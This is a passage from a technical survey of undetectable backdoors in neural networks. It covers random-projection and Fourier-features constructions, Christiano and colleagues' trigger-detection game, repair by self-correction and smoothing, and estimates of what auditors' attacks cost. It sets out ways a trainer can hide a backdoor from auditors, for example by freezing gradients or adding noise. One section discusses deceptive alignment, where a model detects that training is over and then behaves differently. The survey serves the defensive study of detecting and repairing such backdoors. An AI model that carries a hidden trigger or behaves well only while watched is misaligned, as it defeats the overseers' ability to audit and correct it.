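The key is useful only if collisions exist and are hard to find, even when the matrix is random and nobody designed it for secrecy. Such matrices are a standard tool for compressing data. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that a random projection approximately preserves the distances within any fixed, not too large set of points. The guarantee fails if someone picks the points after seeing the matrix. Since A has more columns than rows, it sends some non-zero vectors exactly to zero, and ordinary linear algebra is enough to find them. But those vectors usually have fractional entries, and once they are rounded to small whole numbers, A no longer sends them to zero.

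*Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much difference it makes to require whole-number entries. Let κ be the factor by which A shrinks a vector, relative to a typical vector. Some vectors with whole-number entries from −B to B have κ as low as about (2B + 1)^(−n/m), but the best efficient algorithms only find vectors with κ of about √(m/n)/B. For B = 1 and n/m = 100, these values are about 10⁻⁴⁸ and 0.1.

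Some of the evidence that better algorithms don't exist comes from how the solutions are arranged, and it applies to algorithms that process the columns one at a time and commit to each choice. The stronger evidence is a reduction from lattice problems, which *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) gives for vectors of plus and minus ones. The reduction starts from any lattice and draws normally distributed points, spread so widely that they look uniformly random relative to the lattice's repeating cells. These points form a random matrix. If an algorithm finds a vector that this matrix shrinks unusually far, the same vector combines the points into a lattice vector shorter than the ones the reduction started with. Repeating this would solve the hardest cases of a problem that cryptographers have studied for decades.

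Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that natural neural networks can have cryptographic properties that nobody designed. This is surprising because cryptographic schemes normally depend on exact arithmetic in rigid algebraic structures and tend to break under small changes. The evidence is limited to networks with a frozen random first layer, though, and doesn't cover layers trained by gradient descent. The reduction also needs n to be much larger than m, by a margin that grows with m. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan leave open what happens when the ratio n/m stays constant.

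### The guarantee at 256 by 784

Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Their network turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers whose distances are meant to reflect similarity. Its frozen first layer has 256 rows and 784 columns. A simple classifier using the embeddings reaches about 89% accuracy, while purely linear models reach at most 84%, so the network can still learn something useful under the constraints. The demonstration adds a scaled-up z because changing each pixel by a single grey level would hardly be noticeable.

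At this size the theorem guarantees little. If the actual distance were √(m/n), which is 0.57, the best possible auditor would identify tampered models 79% of the time. The bound has unspecified constants, so the true figure could be higher or lower, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave calculating it to future work. The planting lowers the sum of squares by about 256, or 0.4 standard deviations, so an auditor who uses only the sum-of-squares test is right about 58% of the time, which is a rough minimum for the best possible auditor.

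The guarantee on strength is no better. The factor 2^(n/m) is about 8, and the formula divides it by at least √(nm), which is 448. If the unspecified constant is one, the result is about 0.02, before any loss from depth, so the theorem guarantees the trainer no advantage.

Bogdanov and colleagues nevertheless report that, depending on the settings, the distance between colliding embeddings can be orders of magnitude smaller than the distance between other images of the same class. That seems to require a stronger planting than the theorem covers. By the counting argument, an honest matrix of this size maps the best vector of plus and minus ones to an output only about fourteen times shorter than the typical output.

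### Stronger keys and weaker hiding

In a separate experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a much stronger key in a single random layer and tried to match it without knowing the key. They used three algorithms. One picks the shortest column of A. Another goes through the columns in turn and chooses each entry to keep the running total short. The last rounds a vector that A sends exactly to zero. For the latter two they kept the best of 100 runs. The scores measure the length of Az, so lower is better:

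| n | m | Planted vector | Shortest column | Column by column | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted vector beats the best alternative by a factor of 2 × 10⁸ to 4 × 10⁸. Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly 10⁹, far above what the theorem guarantees for these dimensions.

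At this strength, the trainer loses the statistical guarantee. The chance that an honest 10-by-100 matrix contains any vector of plus and minus ones with a score as low as 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is below 10⁻⁷¹. An auditor with unlimited compute who found one would know that someone had planted it, so detecting tampering and finding the key are again the same task. If the scores are lengths divided by √n, as the figures for single columns suggest, the lowest score for any vector of plus and minus ones in an honest matrix should be about 0.002. A trainer who stayed near that level, where statistical hiding is possible, would beat the best of the three algorithms by a factor of only about 15.

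A very strong planting is also easier to find efficiently. The LLL algorithm (Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, 1982) searches for short vectors in a lattice. If Az is small enough, z corresponds to a vector so much shorter than all the others that LLL is guaranteed to find it. Bogdanov and colleagues tested this for n up to 50, with n = 10m/3, and LLL failed as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3). For n = 50 and m = 15, that limit is 10⁻⁵, while chance alone would produce vectors at around 0.1. Between those values, an exhaustive search would expose the planting but LLL did not.

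Beyond n = 50, they expect rounding errors to stop LLL whatever the value of κ. This is a weaker obstacle than a hardness assumption, because an auditor can use more compute to calculate with more digits. The comparison at n = 100 doesn't include LLL, so the strength of 10⁹ is relative to the three simpler algorithms.

Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that strongly planted models remain computationally undetectable, but they have no proof. This can only be approximately true for the current construction, because an efficient auditor using the sum of squares still has an advantage of about 0.09 at n = 100 and m = 10, but the 2022 definition requires a negligible advantage.

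## Theorems on checking single inputs and repairing models

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still check each input as it arrives or repair the model. The theorems about these two approaches are more favorable to the auditor than those about static detection, but each requires an assumption about the trigger or the model's task.

### The trigger game

Christiano and colleagues define runtime detection through a game between a trainer and an auditor. The models are functions that label every input 0 or 1, and they all come from a fixed class F, such as decision trees up to a certain size. A round has four steps:

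1. The trainer, who knows the auditor's method, chooses an original function f from F and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The trainer chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give x* the opposite label from f, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the auditor receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger. The auditor sees the complete description of the function and has to accept or reject.

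The class is defendable at a given confidence if some method wins that often against every trainer.

It matters that the trainer chooses f before seeing x*. Suppose each function in F labels exactly one input 1 and all others 0. A trainer who saw x* first could choose the f that labels x* 1, and an f* that labels some other random input 1. The two functions disagree on only two inputs, and changing f to f* removes an oddity at x* instead of adding one. In either case, the auditor would receive a function that labels one random input 1, together with an unrelated random input. The two cases look identical, so no method could beat guessing.

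In the actual game, the trainer has to commit to f first. The label of x* under f is then almost certainly 0, since it is 1 only if f is the function that singles out x*. The auditor therefore wins nearly every time by rejecting any input labeled 1.

A trainer who could choose the trigger would have an even easier task. The trainer could take any two functions that agree almost everywhere and choose a trigger on which they differ, because nothing marks either function as the original. The random draw therefore represents a trainer whose planting method has to work for almost any trigger.

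### Unlimited compute: relearn and vote

If the auditor has unlimited compute, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in F can assign every possible combination of labels, and it governs how many examples a learner needs. The class in the last example has a VC dimension of 1, because none of its functions assigns the label 1 to more than one input. For neural networks, the Alignment Research Center estimates that the VC dimension is roughly the number of parameters.

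If d is the VC dimension, the best possible confidence is the larger of one half and 1 − Θ(dε), where Θ hides a constant factor. The auditor can therefore win almost always if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because a trainer who may change only a few labels has to choose a very contorted function, and a learner who sees ordinary examples of its behaviour will usually come up with something simpler.

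In the winning method, the auditor uses the suspect function to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, learns a new function from those examples alone, and records its prediction for the input being checked. The auditor repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output.

The sample is small enough that, with probability at least 4/5, it contains no input on which f and f* disagree, so all its labels match those of the original function. When ε is far below 1/d, the sample is also large enough for the learner to predict well. Voting then corrects for the occasional sample that does contain an input on which f and f* disagree.

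With enough votes, the proof gives a confidence of at least 1 − 15dε. The trainer can limit any auditor's confidence to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, though never below one half, by picking d inputs that F can label in any combination and changing only the trigger's label. The other labels then carry no information about the trigger's original label.

For the model of 10¹¹ parameters from the background section, with d taken as 10¹¹, the guarantee reaches 99% only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 1.5 × 10¹⁴. If it affects one input in 10¹¹, the trainer can in the worst case reduce every auditor to guessing. At the lower rate, each vote needs 3 × 10¹³ examples, three times the original training data, and about 920 votes are enough to keep the extra risk from voting to half a percentage point. If ordinary training could stand in for the theorem's learner, the procedure would take as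 much compute as nearly 2,800 repeats of the original training run. The auditor could keep the relearned models, though, and check each later input with about 920 forward passes.

The theorem's learner runs in exponential time, unlike ordinary training. The Alignment Research Center argues that such compute-intensive methods are worth studying because they may have efficient approximations, just as gradient descent is an efficient approximation to an optimal learner.

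### Polynomial time: learnable classes and circuits

A polynomial-time auditor can use the same method whenever the class has an efficient learner. Formally, the class must be efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, to any desired accuracy and confidence. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class is efficiently defendable, as long as ε is below one over some polynomial.

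The converse is false, because a class can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. One example is a collection of 2ⁿ functions whose labels are all independent coin tosses. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the trainer has no permissible f* to choose and an auditor who accepts everything wins. The paper that introduced this example acknowledges that it is contrived and reports no success in finding a natural class that is efficiently defendable but provably not efficiently learnable.

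If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable, even if the backdoor affects only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. Circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so under these assumptions no efficient auditing method can work for all networks either.

The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which turns a secret n-bit key K and an input into a bit that looks random to anyone without the key. The original f is an obfuscated program for this function. To make f*, the trainer replaces K with a "punctured" key, which can be used to compute the function everywhere except at x* and reveals nothing about its value there. The trainer then stores the wrong bit for x* and obfuscates the result.

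Even with the whole program and the trigger, the auditor can detect the change only negligibly better than by guessing. The reasons resemble those in the construction of Kalavasis and colleagues. A program with the punctured key and the correct stored bit computes the same function as f, so the obfuscator hides the difference between the two. Replacing the correct bit with the wrong one is also undetectable, because both bits are equally plausible to anyone who has only the punctured key.

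Only the limit on the auditor's compute protects this trainer. The VC dimension of polynomial-size circuits is polynomial in n, so at ε = 2⁻ⁿ an auditor with unlimited compute wins almost every time. It can, for example, search the 2ⁿ keys for one that reproduces the suspect function on a sample of inputs, then use that key to compute the correct label for the input being checked. Trying every key takes about 10⁹ trials for a 30-bit key and 3 × 10³⁸ for a 128-bit key.

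Some cases between the learnable classes and general circuits remain open. Christiano and colleagues ask about circuits of logarithmic depth, which are not efficiently learnable under a standard cryptographic assumption but may be too simple to support this kind of obfuscation.

### One evaluation: the depth of a leaf

For decision trees, the auditor needs no more compute than the model. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at each fork, goes left or right accordingly, and ends at a leaf that holds the label. The result covers trees with polynomially many leaves and inputs drawn uniformly from all strings of n bits. The auditor follows the suspect input down the tree, counts the distinct bits tested, and rejects the input if there are too many.

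In a tree with 1,024 leaves, a leaf at depth 30 fixes 30 bits, so a uniformly random input reaches it with probability 2⁻³⁰. Since the tree has 2¹⁰ leaves, the probability that such an input reaches depth 30 or more is at most 2¹⁰ · 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. An auditor who rejects every input that gets this deep will therefore almost never reject a uniformly random input.

A trigger gets this deep if the backdoor is rare enough. The original and backdoored trees give opposite labels to every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both. If the two leaves are at depths a and b, together they fix at most a + b bits, so these inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total. That share can't exceed ε, so if ε is below 2⁻⁶⁰, the depths add up to more than 60. The trigger was picked at random after the trainer had fixed the original tree, so its depth there is below 30 except about one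 time in a million. Its depth in the backdoored tree is then above 30, and the auditor rejects the trigger.

The limit of 2⁻⁶⁰ is strict, since it allows the backdoor to affect only one input in 10¹⁸, but it covers the worst original tree. If every leaf of the original tree is at depth 10, the same argument works for any ε up to 2⁻⁴⁰.

This method and relearning differ in approach as well as in compute. This one looks at how the tree arrives at its answer for the given input, and never runs the tree on any other. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic. Their argument relies on the input bits being independent, but they suspect that similar methods exist for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps even when inputs are not uniformly distributed.

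### When the trigger is not random

Christiano and colleagues raise the main objection to the game themselves: in deceptive alignment, the trigger would not be random.

The theorem about unlimited compute initially seems encouraging even here, because relearning and voting works when ε is small compared with 1/d. The Alignment Research Center considers that a reasonable assumption if the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, since training would correct a deceptive model that differed from a well-behaved one on many training inputs.

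But the relearned models are never trained on the trigger, so their output on it depends on how the learning method generalises. In the game this is harmless, because the trigger has no special connection with the learner. In deceptive alignment, a learning process of the same kind produced the fault, and repeating it could easily produce the fault again. All the votes might then match the deceptive model's output, and the auditor would accept the input. Other ways of favouring "normal" functions may fail similarly. The Center mentions a worry that many of them favour deception, because reasoning towards a goal is a more general strategy than a collection of narrow habits.

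Christiano and colleagues see somewhat more promise in a variant that doesn't relearn from scratch. The auditor draws a random function near the suspect one and rejects the input if the two functions label it differently. The probability of drawing a given function falls exponentially with the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the suspect one. In the game, this works nearly as well as voting and needs only one draw. For a neural network, the auditor might approximate it by adding random noise to the weights. They hope it could even expose odd behaviour in the original function, which relearning uses as its standard.

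They place more hope in mechanistic defences. A deceptive model must contain some mechanism that detects when training is over, which should be active on a trigger and inactive on most other inputs. An auditor who could recognise this mechanism would not need the trigger to be random and would not have to trust a second round of learning.

The decision tree is the main worked example so far. A natural extension to Boolean formulas would have the auditor check whether any gate is receiving a combination of bits that is rare on random inputs, but Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored version also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1. Written in the obvious way for n-bit inputs, the backdoored formula has a part that turns on for only one random input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, or about one in a trillion for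 41 bits. Read rewrote it so that every gate receives each possible combination of bits at least one time in eight. The auditor would first have to rewrite the formula in a form that exposes the rare part, and no general method for doing this is known.

The Alignment Research Center also proposes variants of the game. In one, the trainer can choose any trigger that meets a condition, but the condition takes a lot of compute to check. In another, the trainer has limited compute. In a third, the auditor receives the trainer's computation as a stand-in for the training process.

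### Repair by self-correction

Repair does not require a random trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker choose both the model and the input to attack, and makes assumptions about the task instead. Its method derives from 1980s work on programs that correct their own errors.

Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results. With n = 100, x = 57, y = 68 and u = 81, the intermediate results are 38 and 87, and their sum is 25, which is correct. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with a new random u each time, the majority answer is wrong only about 1% of the time. This takes 303 calls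 to P and doesn't tell the user which inputs P gets wrong.

The example assumes that the errors are scattered at random. A malicious programmer could instead corrupt every sum that involves x = 57, which is only 1% of the table, and the first call would then always fail. To withstand such an attacker, the auditor has to choose queries that each look, taken alone, like an ordinary random input. The attacker could then spoil a large share of the queries only by making the model inaccurate overall, which the auditor would notice in a simple test.

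The security goal is for the repaired model to be accurate and to have essentially the same distribution whichever accurate model the attacker supplied, so that the attacker's choice has essentially no influence on the outcome. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues achieve this for three kinds of task.

The simplest case is a linear function of n real-valued inputs. To find the label of an input x*, the auditor queries the suspect model at two random points on a line through x*, each of which is uniformly distributed over the input region on its own. Two values determine a linear function along a line, so the auditor can extrapolate to x*, and taking the median of several attempts removes the effect of corrupted points. The number of queries doesn't depend on n and the auditor needs no labelled data, whereas learning the function from scratch would take at least on the order of n examples. But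 extrapolation magnifies errors, so for a final error of at most δ, the suspect model has to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For n = 1,000, that is 1/20,000 of the permitted error.

Polynomials of degree k work the same way with k + 1 points on the line, but the magnification grows to the order of (nk²)ᵏ. For 100 inputs and degree 3, that is about 7 × 10⁸, ignoring constant factors.

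The third kind of task has inputs of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the values. The method requires every nonzero weight in the true function to be at least τ in size. If the suspect model is accurate enough, its weights differ from the true ones by at most τ/3. Every parity that belongs in the function then has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in size in the suspect model, and every other parity has a weight of at most τ/3. The auditor finds the parities with large weights using a known query algorithm, then replaces those weights with estimates from trusted examples. The auditor therefore takes only the list of parities from the suspect model, and every sufficiently accurate model yields the same list.

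Decision trees of depth log₂ n satisfy the requirement. For n = 1,024, the depth is 10, and the standard method for learning such trees from random examples takes on the order of n^(log n), or 10³⁰, steps. Repair takes polynomial time, but it requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million, and few real classifiers come close to that accuracy.

### When repair costs as much as relearning

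All these savings come from structure in the task. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also consider a task with no structure, where the correct label of each input is an independent coin toss. Querying the suspect model on some inputs then gives no information about the others, so a repairer can do little more than record labels input by input. If the repairer uses k labelled examples and q queries, someone who ignores the suspect model can do equally well with about 2(k + q) labelled examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also use a 2009 theorem by Feldman to show that, without any assumption about the distribution of inputs, queries can't make repair much more efficient than learning from random examples.

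These lower bounds apply to an auditor who can only query the model. It is not known whether access to the weights would reduce the work needed for repair, but the result on circuits shows that such access doesn't always help with runtime detection.

The bounds rule out repairing a model with less compute than training takes, but an auditor with a training-sized budget can still discard the suspect model and train another on trusted data. This removes any backdoor that existed only in the discarded model. However, the auditor needs data and expertise to do this, and lacking these is often why someone buys a model instead of training one. If the fault came from ordinary training, the new model may also have it.

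Continuing to train the suspect model for a while takes less compute, but a trainer can prevent it from changing the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a trainer can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but has a zero gradient for every measure of error. The rewrite adds one layer and increases the network's size by only a constant factor. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged, however many steps the auditor takes. An auditor with the weights would at least notice this, because an ordinary network does not have a zero gradient for every measure of error.

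### Averaging over nearby inputs

The 2022 paper also describes a repair applied each time the model is used. The auditor runs the model on many copies of the input with random noise added and averages the outputs. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate and the outputs lie between −1 and 1, moving the input by a distance r changes the average by at most 3.84 r/σ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this without any other assumption about the model.

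The compute is modest. By their bound, about 106,000 forward passes are enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 99% probability, and about 1,060 are enough to estimate it to within 0.1. Neither number depends on the size of the model or the input.

To keep a trigger's effect below 0.25, the auditor needs σ to be at least 15 times the length of the change the trigger makes, but noise also blurs the correct answer. If the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance and the input has D coordinates, smoothing may add up to 2Lσ√D to the average error.

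The Fourier-features backdoor illustrates the conflict. For an input with 10,000 coordinates, its key can have a length of 20, so σ has to be about 300. The bound on the added error is then about 60,000 L, which gives a useful guarantee only if the true function is almost flat. A trainer who knows σ can also choose a larger trigger, or use error-correcting codes so that a signature-based backdoor keeps working despite the noise.

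Smoothing also protects against only one kind of backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a tax authority that buys a model to flag fraudulent returns. One dishonest supplier sells tax evaders small changes to the wording of their address, which smoothing could neutralise. Another keeps a secret list of people whose returns always pass. That supplier can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near each favoured return without visibly reducing overall accuracy, so the average over those inputs is just as wrong as the original answer. Self-correction avoids this because its queries are spread over all inputs.

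### Compute before and after the input arrives

A trainer who knows σ can evade smoothing because the auditor chose the defence before the trainer chose the trigger. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) examine how much compute each side needs when one must commit first. Their setting has no planted backdoor. The defender trains the model, and the attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails.

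In a fixed defence, the defender publishes a model and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs, and keeps secret only a string that the rule uses. The attacker studies the model and the rule, then sends a batch of inputs. The defence holds if the model answers most of them correctly, or if the rule flags them at a noticeably different rate from ordinary inputs.

For classification, Gluch and colleagues prove that a quadratic advantage in compute is enough for at least one side, attacker or defender, to win. If a task is learnable with slightly less than √S operations, then there is a fixed defence that uses about S operations and withstands every attacker using much less than √S, or an attack that uses about S operations and succeeds against every defender using much less than √S, or both. The theorem doesn't determine which exists for a given task.

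For a task that takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations to learn, a quadratic advantage means that S would have to exceed about 4 × 10⁴⁹, which no auditor will ever have. The guarantees are also weak. With one choice of constants, the defence ensures only that either the model errs on at most a quarter of the attacker's inputs or the two flagging rates differ by 0.00005.

Their result on generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers, is closer to an auditor's situation. It compares a fixed defence with one that does further computation after the input arrives. Under several strong cryptographic assumptions, they construct tasks for which the second kind of defence is strictly better:

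- A defender who spends about S operations on training, and about √S more on answering, withstands attackers with about S operations.
- No fixed defence costing about S withstands even attackers who have about √S times the cost of running the published model once.

Both statements leave out polynomial factors, which could be large. If those factors were 1, the model of 10¹¹ parameters would give √S = 2.4 × 10¹², or twelve forward passes. An attacker with 8% of the training compute could then defeat every fixed defence, and twelve extra passes per batch of inputs would be enough to withstand an attacker with as much compute as the training run.

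## Attack costs at real sizes

The asymptotic theorems don't determine how much compute an attack needs at a particular size. As a yardstick, this section uses the 10¹¹-parameter model from the background section and an auditor with as much compute as its training took, 6 × 10²⁴ (about 2⁸²) operations.

### Searching for a key

The simplest attack tries every key. An n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, and the auditor finds the right one about halfway through on average. The total compute is the number of guesses times the compute per guess. At best, a guess would take one operation, but the auditor would have to isolate the calculation that uses the key. If each guess requires running the model, it takes at least one forward pass, and the budget allows only 3 × 10¹³ guesses, or about 2⁴⁵.

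| Key length | Possible keys | Training budgets needed, at one operation per guess | Training budgets needed, at one forward pass per guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.04 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 2,400 |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.2 | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 6 × 10¹³ | 10²⁵ |

A well-funded auditor can therefore break any key of up to about 45 bits. Between 45 and 80 bits, success depends on whether the auditor can test a guess without running the model. In the obfuscated language models of Kalavasis and colleagues, for example, the auditor would have to write each guess into a prompt. With 1,000-token prompts, the auditor could break keys of only up to about 35 bits.

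A 128-bit key is safe in every case. Even at one operation per guess, the search takes about 2⁴⁶ training budgets, so the auditor's budget would have to double 46 times.

### When the gap is only polynomial

Some ways of hiding something have a gap that is smaller than exponential. In the 1970s, Ralph Merkle proposed a way for two people to agree on a secret key while someone listens to everything they send. The first person sends N puzzles, each of which takes about N steps to solve and contains a different key and serial number. The second person picks one puzzle at random, solves it, and announces the serial number inside. Each of them does about N steps of work, but the eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle contains that serial number and has to solve about half of them on average, which takes about N²/2 steps.

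An auditor with a larger compute budget can overcome a gap like this. Suppose the model uses one forward pass, 2 × 10¹¹ operations, to hide something, and the auditor needs the square of that number to find it. The auditor then needs 4 × 10²² operations, less than 1% of the training budget. If the auditor needs the cube, the total is 8 × 10³³ operations, more than a billion training budgets. A budget equal to the training budget is enough only if the exponent is below about 2.2.

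The result reverses if the hiding happens during training. A trainer who uses a whole training run for hiding would force the auditor to perform 3.6 × 10⁴⁹ operations, even with a quadratic gap. The break-even point is 2.4 × 10¹² operations of hiding, or twelve forward passes.

A quadratic gap favours the auditor when the model has to do the hiding within the small amount of compute in a forward pass. A trainer who can choose a secret key in advance has no reason to accept a quadratic gap, because ordinary cryptography offers an exponential one for little more effort.

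### Sparse PCA: what a training budget buys

The compute needed to break the white-box constructions is harder to estimate than that of a key search, because the best attacks exploit the structure of the underlying problems. In the ReLU construction, the auditor has m weight vectors, one per hidden unit, each with d coordinates, and has to detect extra variance θ along a secret direction with k non-zero coordinates.

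If θ is greater than √(d/m), ordinary principal component analysis is enough, because the covariance matrix of the weights has an eigenvalue visibly above the range that random weights produce, however many coordinates the direction uses. Below that threshold, the auditor must use the sparsity. One method that takes little compute measures each coordinate's variance and looks for unusually large values. The method that takes the most compute tries every set of k coordinates.

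*Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) introduced a family of attacks between these two. The auditor picks ℓ coordinates and a sign for each, adds up the signed weights, and measures how much the sum varies across hidden units. In an honest network, the variance of the sum is about ℓ. If all ℓ coordinates belong to the secret direction and the signs are right, the variance is ℓ + θℓ²/k. The auditor tries every combination of size ℓ and keeps the one with the highest variance. Finding part of the direction is enough if this variance clearly exceeds the highest that chance would produce across all the combinations.

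When θ is a constant fraction of the threshold, the required ℓ grows roughly as k²/d and the running time as exp(k²/d), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a weaker signal, the exponent becomes k²/(θ²m). The attack therefore takes more than polynomial time but much less time than an exhaustive search.

The theorem has explicit constants, so it is possible to work out a case. Take d = 10,000 inputs, m = 5,000 hidden units and θ = 1, with all non-zero coordinates of equal size. Ordinary principal component analysis fails here, because it would need θ above 1.41. If each combination costs ℓ² operations, a guaranteed detection costs:

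| Non-zero coordinates k | Required ℓ | Combinations to try | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 × 10⁴ | negligible |
| 11 | 6 | 9 × 10²² | half a training budget |
| 12 | 7 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2,000 training budgets |
| 21 | 21 | 4 × 10⁷⁰ | 3 × 10⁴⁸ training budgets |

Going from a trivial calculation to a whole training budget raises the number of coordinates from 4 to 11. The trainer could use almost 100 in this construction, and above 21 the theorem gives no guarantee for any ℓ. Constants in proofs tend to be pessimistic, and a direct estimate of the noise suggests that the smaller search would work up to about 12 coordinates and the larger up to about 26, but the ratio is similar.

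Polynomial-time methods may do better than this table in part of the range. For example, covariance thresholding works for k up to some constant times √d, where √d is 100 here. To be safe from covariance thresholding, the trainer needs k well above θ√m, which means a weak signal or a narrow layer. With more than 10,000 hidden units, ordinary principal component analysis would find the direction at θ = 1 for any k in about 10¹² operations, equivalent to only a few forward passes of the large model.

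Better algorithms could exist, but Ding and colleagues give evidence against a substantial improvement. They show that no low-degree polynomial in the data can separate the two cases when k is too large for their attack. Extending this result from polynomials to all algorithms relies on a conjecture. For several similar problems, the conjecture correctly predicts the performance of the best known methods.

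### Lattice problems: how many dimensions are enough

The Fourier-features backdoor is based on Continuous Learning With Errors. In *Continuous LWE*, Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) pointed out that their quantum reduction from lattice problems can also be seen as a new way to attack those problems. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) added a reduction from ordinary Learning With Errors that doesn't require a quantum computer, and a version for sparse secrets like those in the backdoor. It also gives a reduction in the opposite direction, so an auditor can use existing attacks on Learning With Errors.

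These reductions limit what the proof of undetectability guarantees at a given size. Cryptographers commonly estimate that the best classical algorithms need about 2^(0.292n) operations to find a shortest vector in an n-dimensional lattice, ignoring smaller factors. If a lattice problem in n dimensions takes little compute to solve, it can't protect a backdoor whose key has n coordinates.

| Dimensions | Operations | In training budgets |
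|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 × 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 200 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 280 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 |
| 400 | 10³⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |

In the earlier example with 10,000 input coordinates and a key that changes 100 of them, the reduction gives no protection even against an auditor with a laptop. The backdoor might still be hard to find, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. If the key's size is the square root of the number of inputs, the trainer needs about 78,000 inputs before solving the lattice problem takes as much compute as training the large model. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, which allows a key of 388 coordinates. Solving the lattice problem would then take about two billion times the compute used to train the large model. These figures are upper limits on what the proof can guarantee, since the reductions lose some efficiency and start from approximate versions of the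 problem, which can be easier.

The auditor also has a fast attack if the noise is extremely small. In the backdoored network, each weight vector's inner product with the key is a half-integer plus noise. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions have a linear combination that equals zero, and the auditor can calculate its coefficients. Without noise, the same combination of the unknown half-integers must also equal zero. The LLL algorithm, which Bogdanov and colleagues tried on their own construction, is good at finding such hidden integer relations. The auditor can then use the half-integers to calculate the key.

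Noise far too small to make the backdoor unreliable can still hide the relation. With a 100-coordinate key of length 20, each inner product has about a hundred plausible values, so 101 vectors allow about 10²⁰² combinations. Many of these add up to nearly zero by chance, and the true one can be identified only if the noise is below roughly 10⁻²⁰⁰. A competent trainer will therefore use more noise than that, which defeats the attack.

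### Normality tests on a Fourier-features backdoor

Three groups implemented backdoors of these kinds in 2026 and tested whether detectors could find them. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the Fourier-features network with standard Python libraries. The network in their main test had 64 inputs and 1,200 hidden units, and the key had 10 coordinates. The key changed the predicted label for 87% of examples, while a random fake key of the same kind changed it for 49%, which is what chance would give. When they allowed a deviation from a half-integer of only a thousandth instead of a tenth, the real key changed the label for 99.8% of examples.

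They then compared the tampered network with an honest one in six ways. Three tests examined the weights:

- the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of the weights with the normal distribution
- the Shapiro–Wilk test, another test of normality
- a count of eigenvalues outside the range that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for random matrices

The other three compared the networks' outputs on ordinary inputs, and none found a significant difference. Collins and colleagues repeated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests at ten settings, with up to 128 inputs and keys of 5 to 40 coordinates, and again found no significant difference.

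This is very weak evidence about a well-funded auditor, because the weight tests had almost no chance of detecting the layers. The layers are visible only along the secret direction, and the distribution of any single coordinate is almost exactly normal. If a key of length 2√10 is spread evenly over 10 coordinates, the distribution of one weight differs from the normal distribution by about one part in 10³⁰⁸. A test would need more than 10⁶⁰⁰ weights to detect the difference, and the network has 76,800. The eigenvalue count is similarly uninformative, because the layered distribution has practically the same variance as the normal one in every direction, including the secret one.

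Collins and colleagues knew their tests might lack power, so they checked by comparing two honest networks, and also found no difference. These comparisons show that the tests don't raise false alarms, but not that they would detect tampering. To show that, they would have needed a tampered network that the tests could catch.

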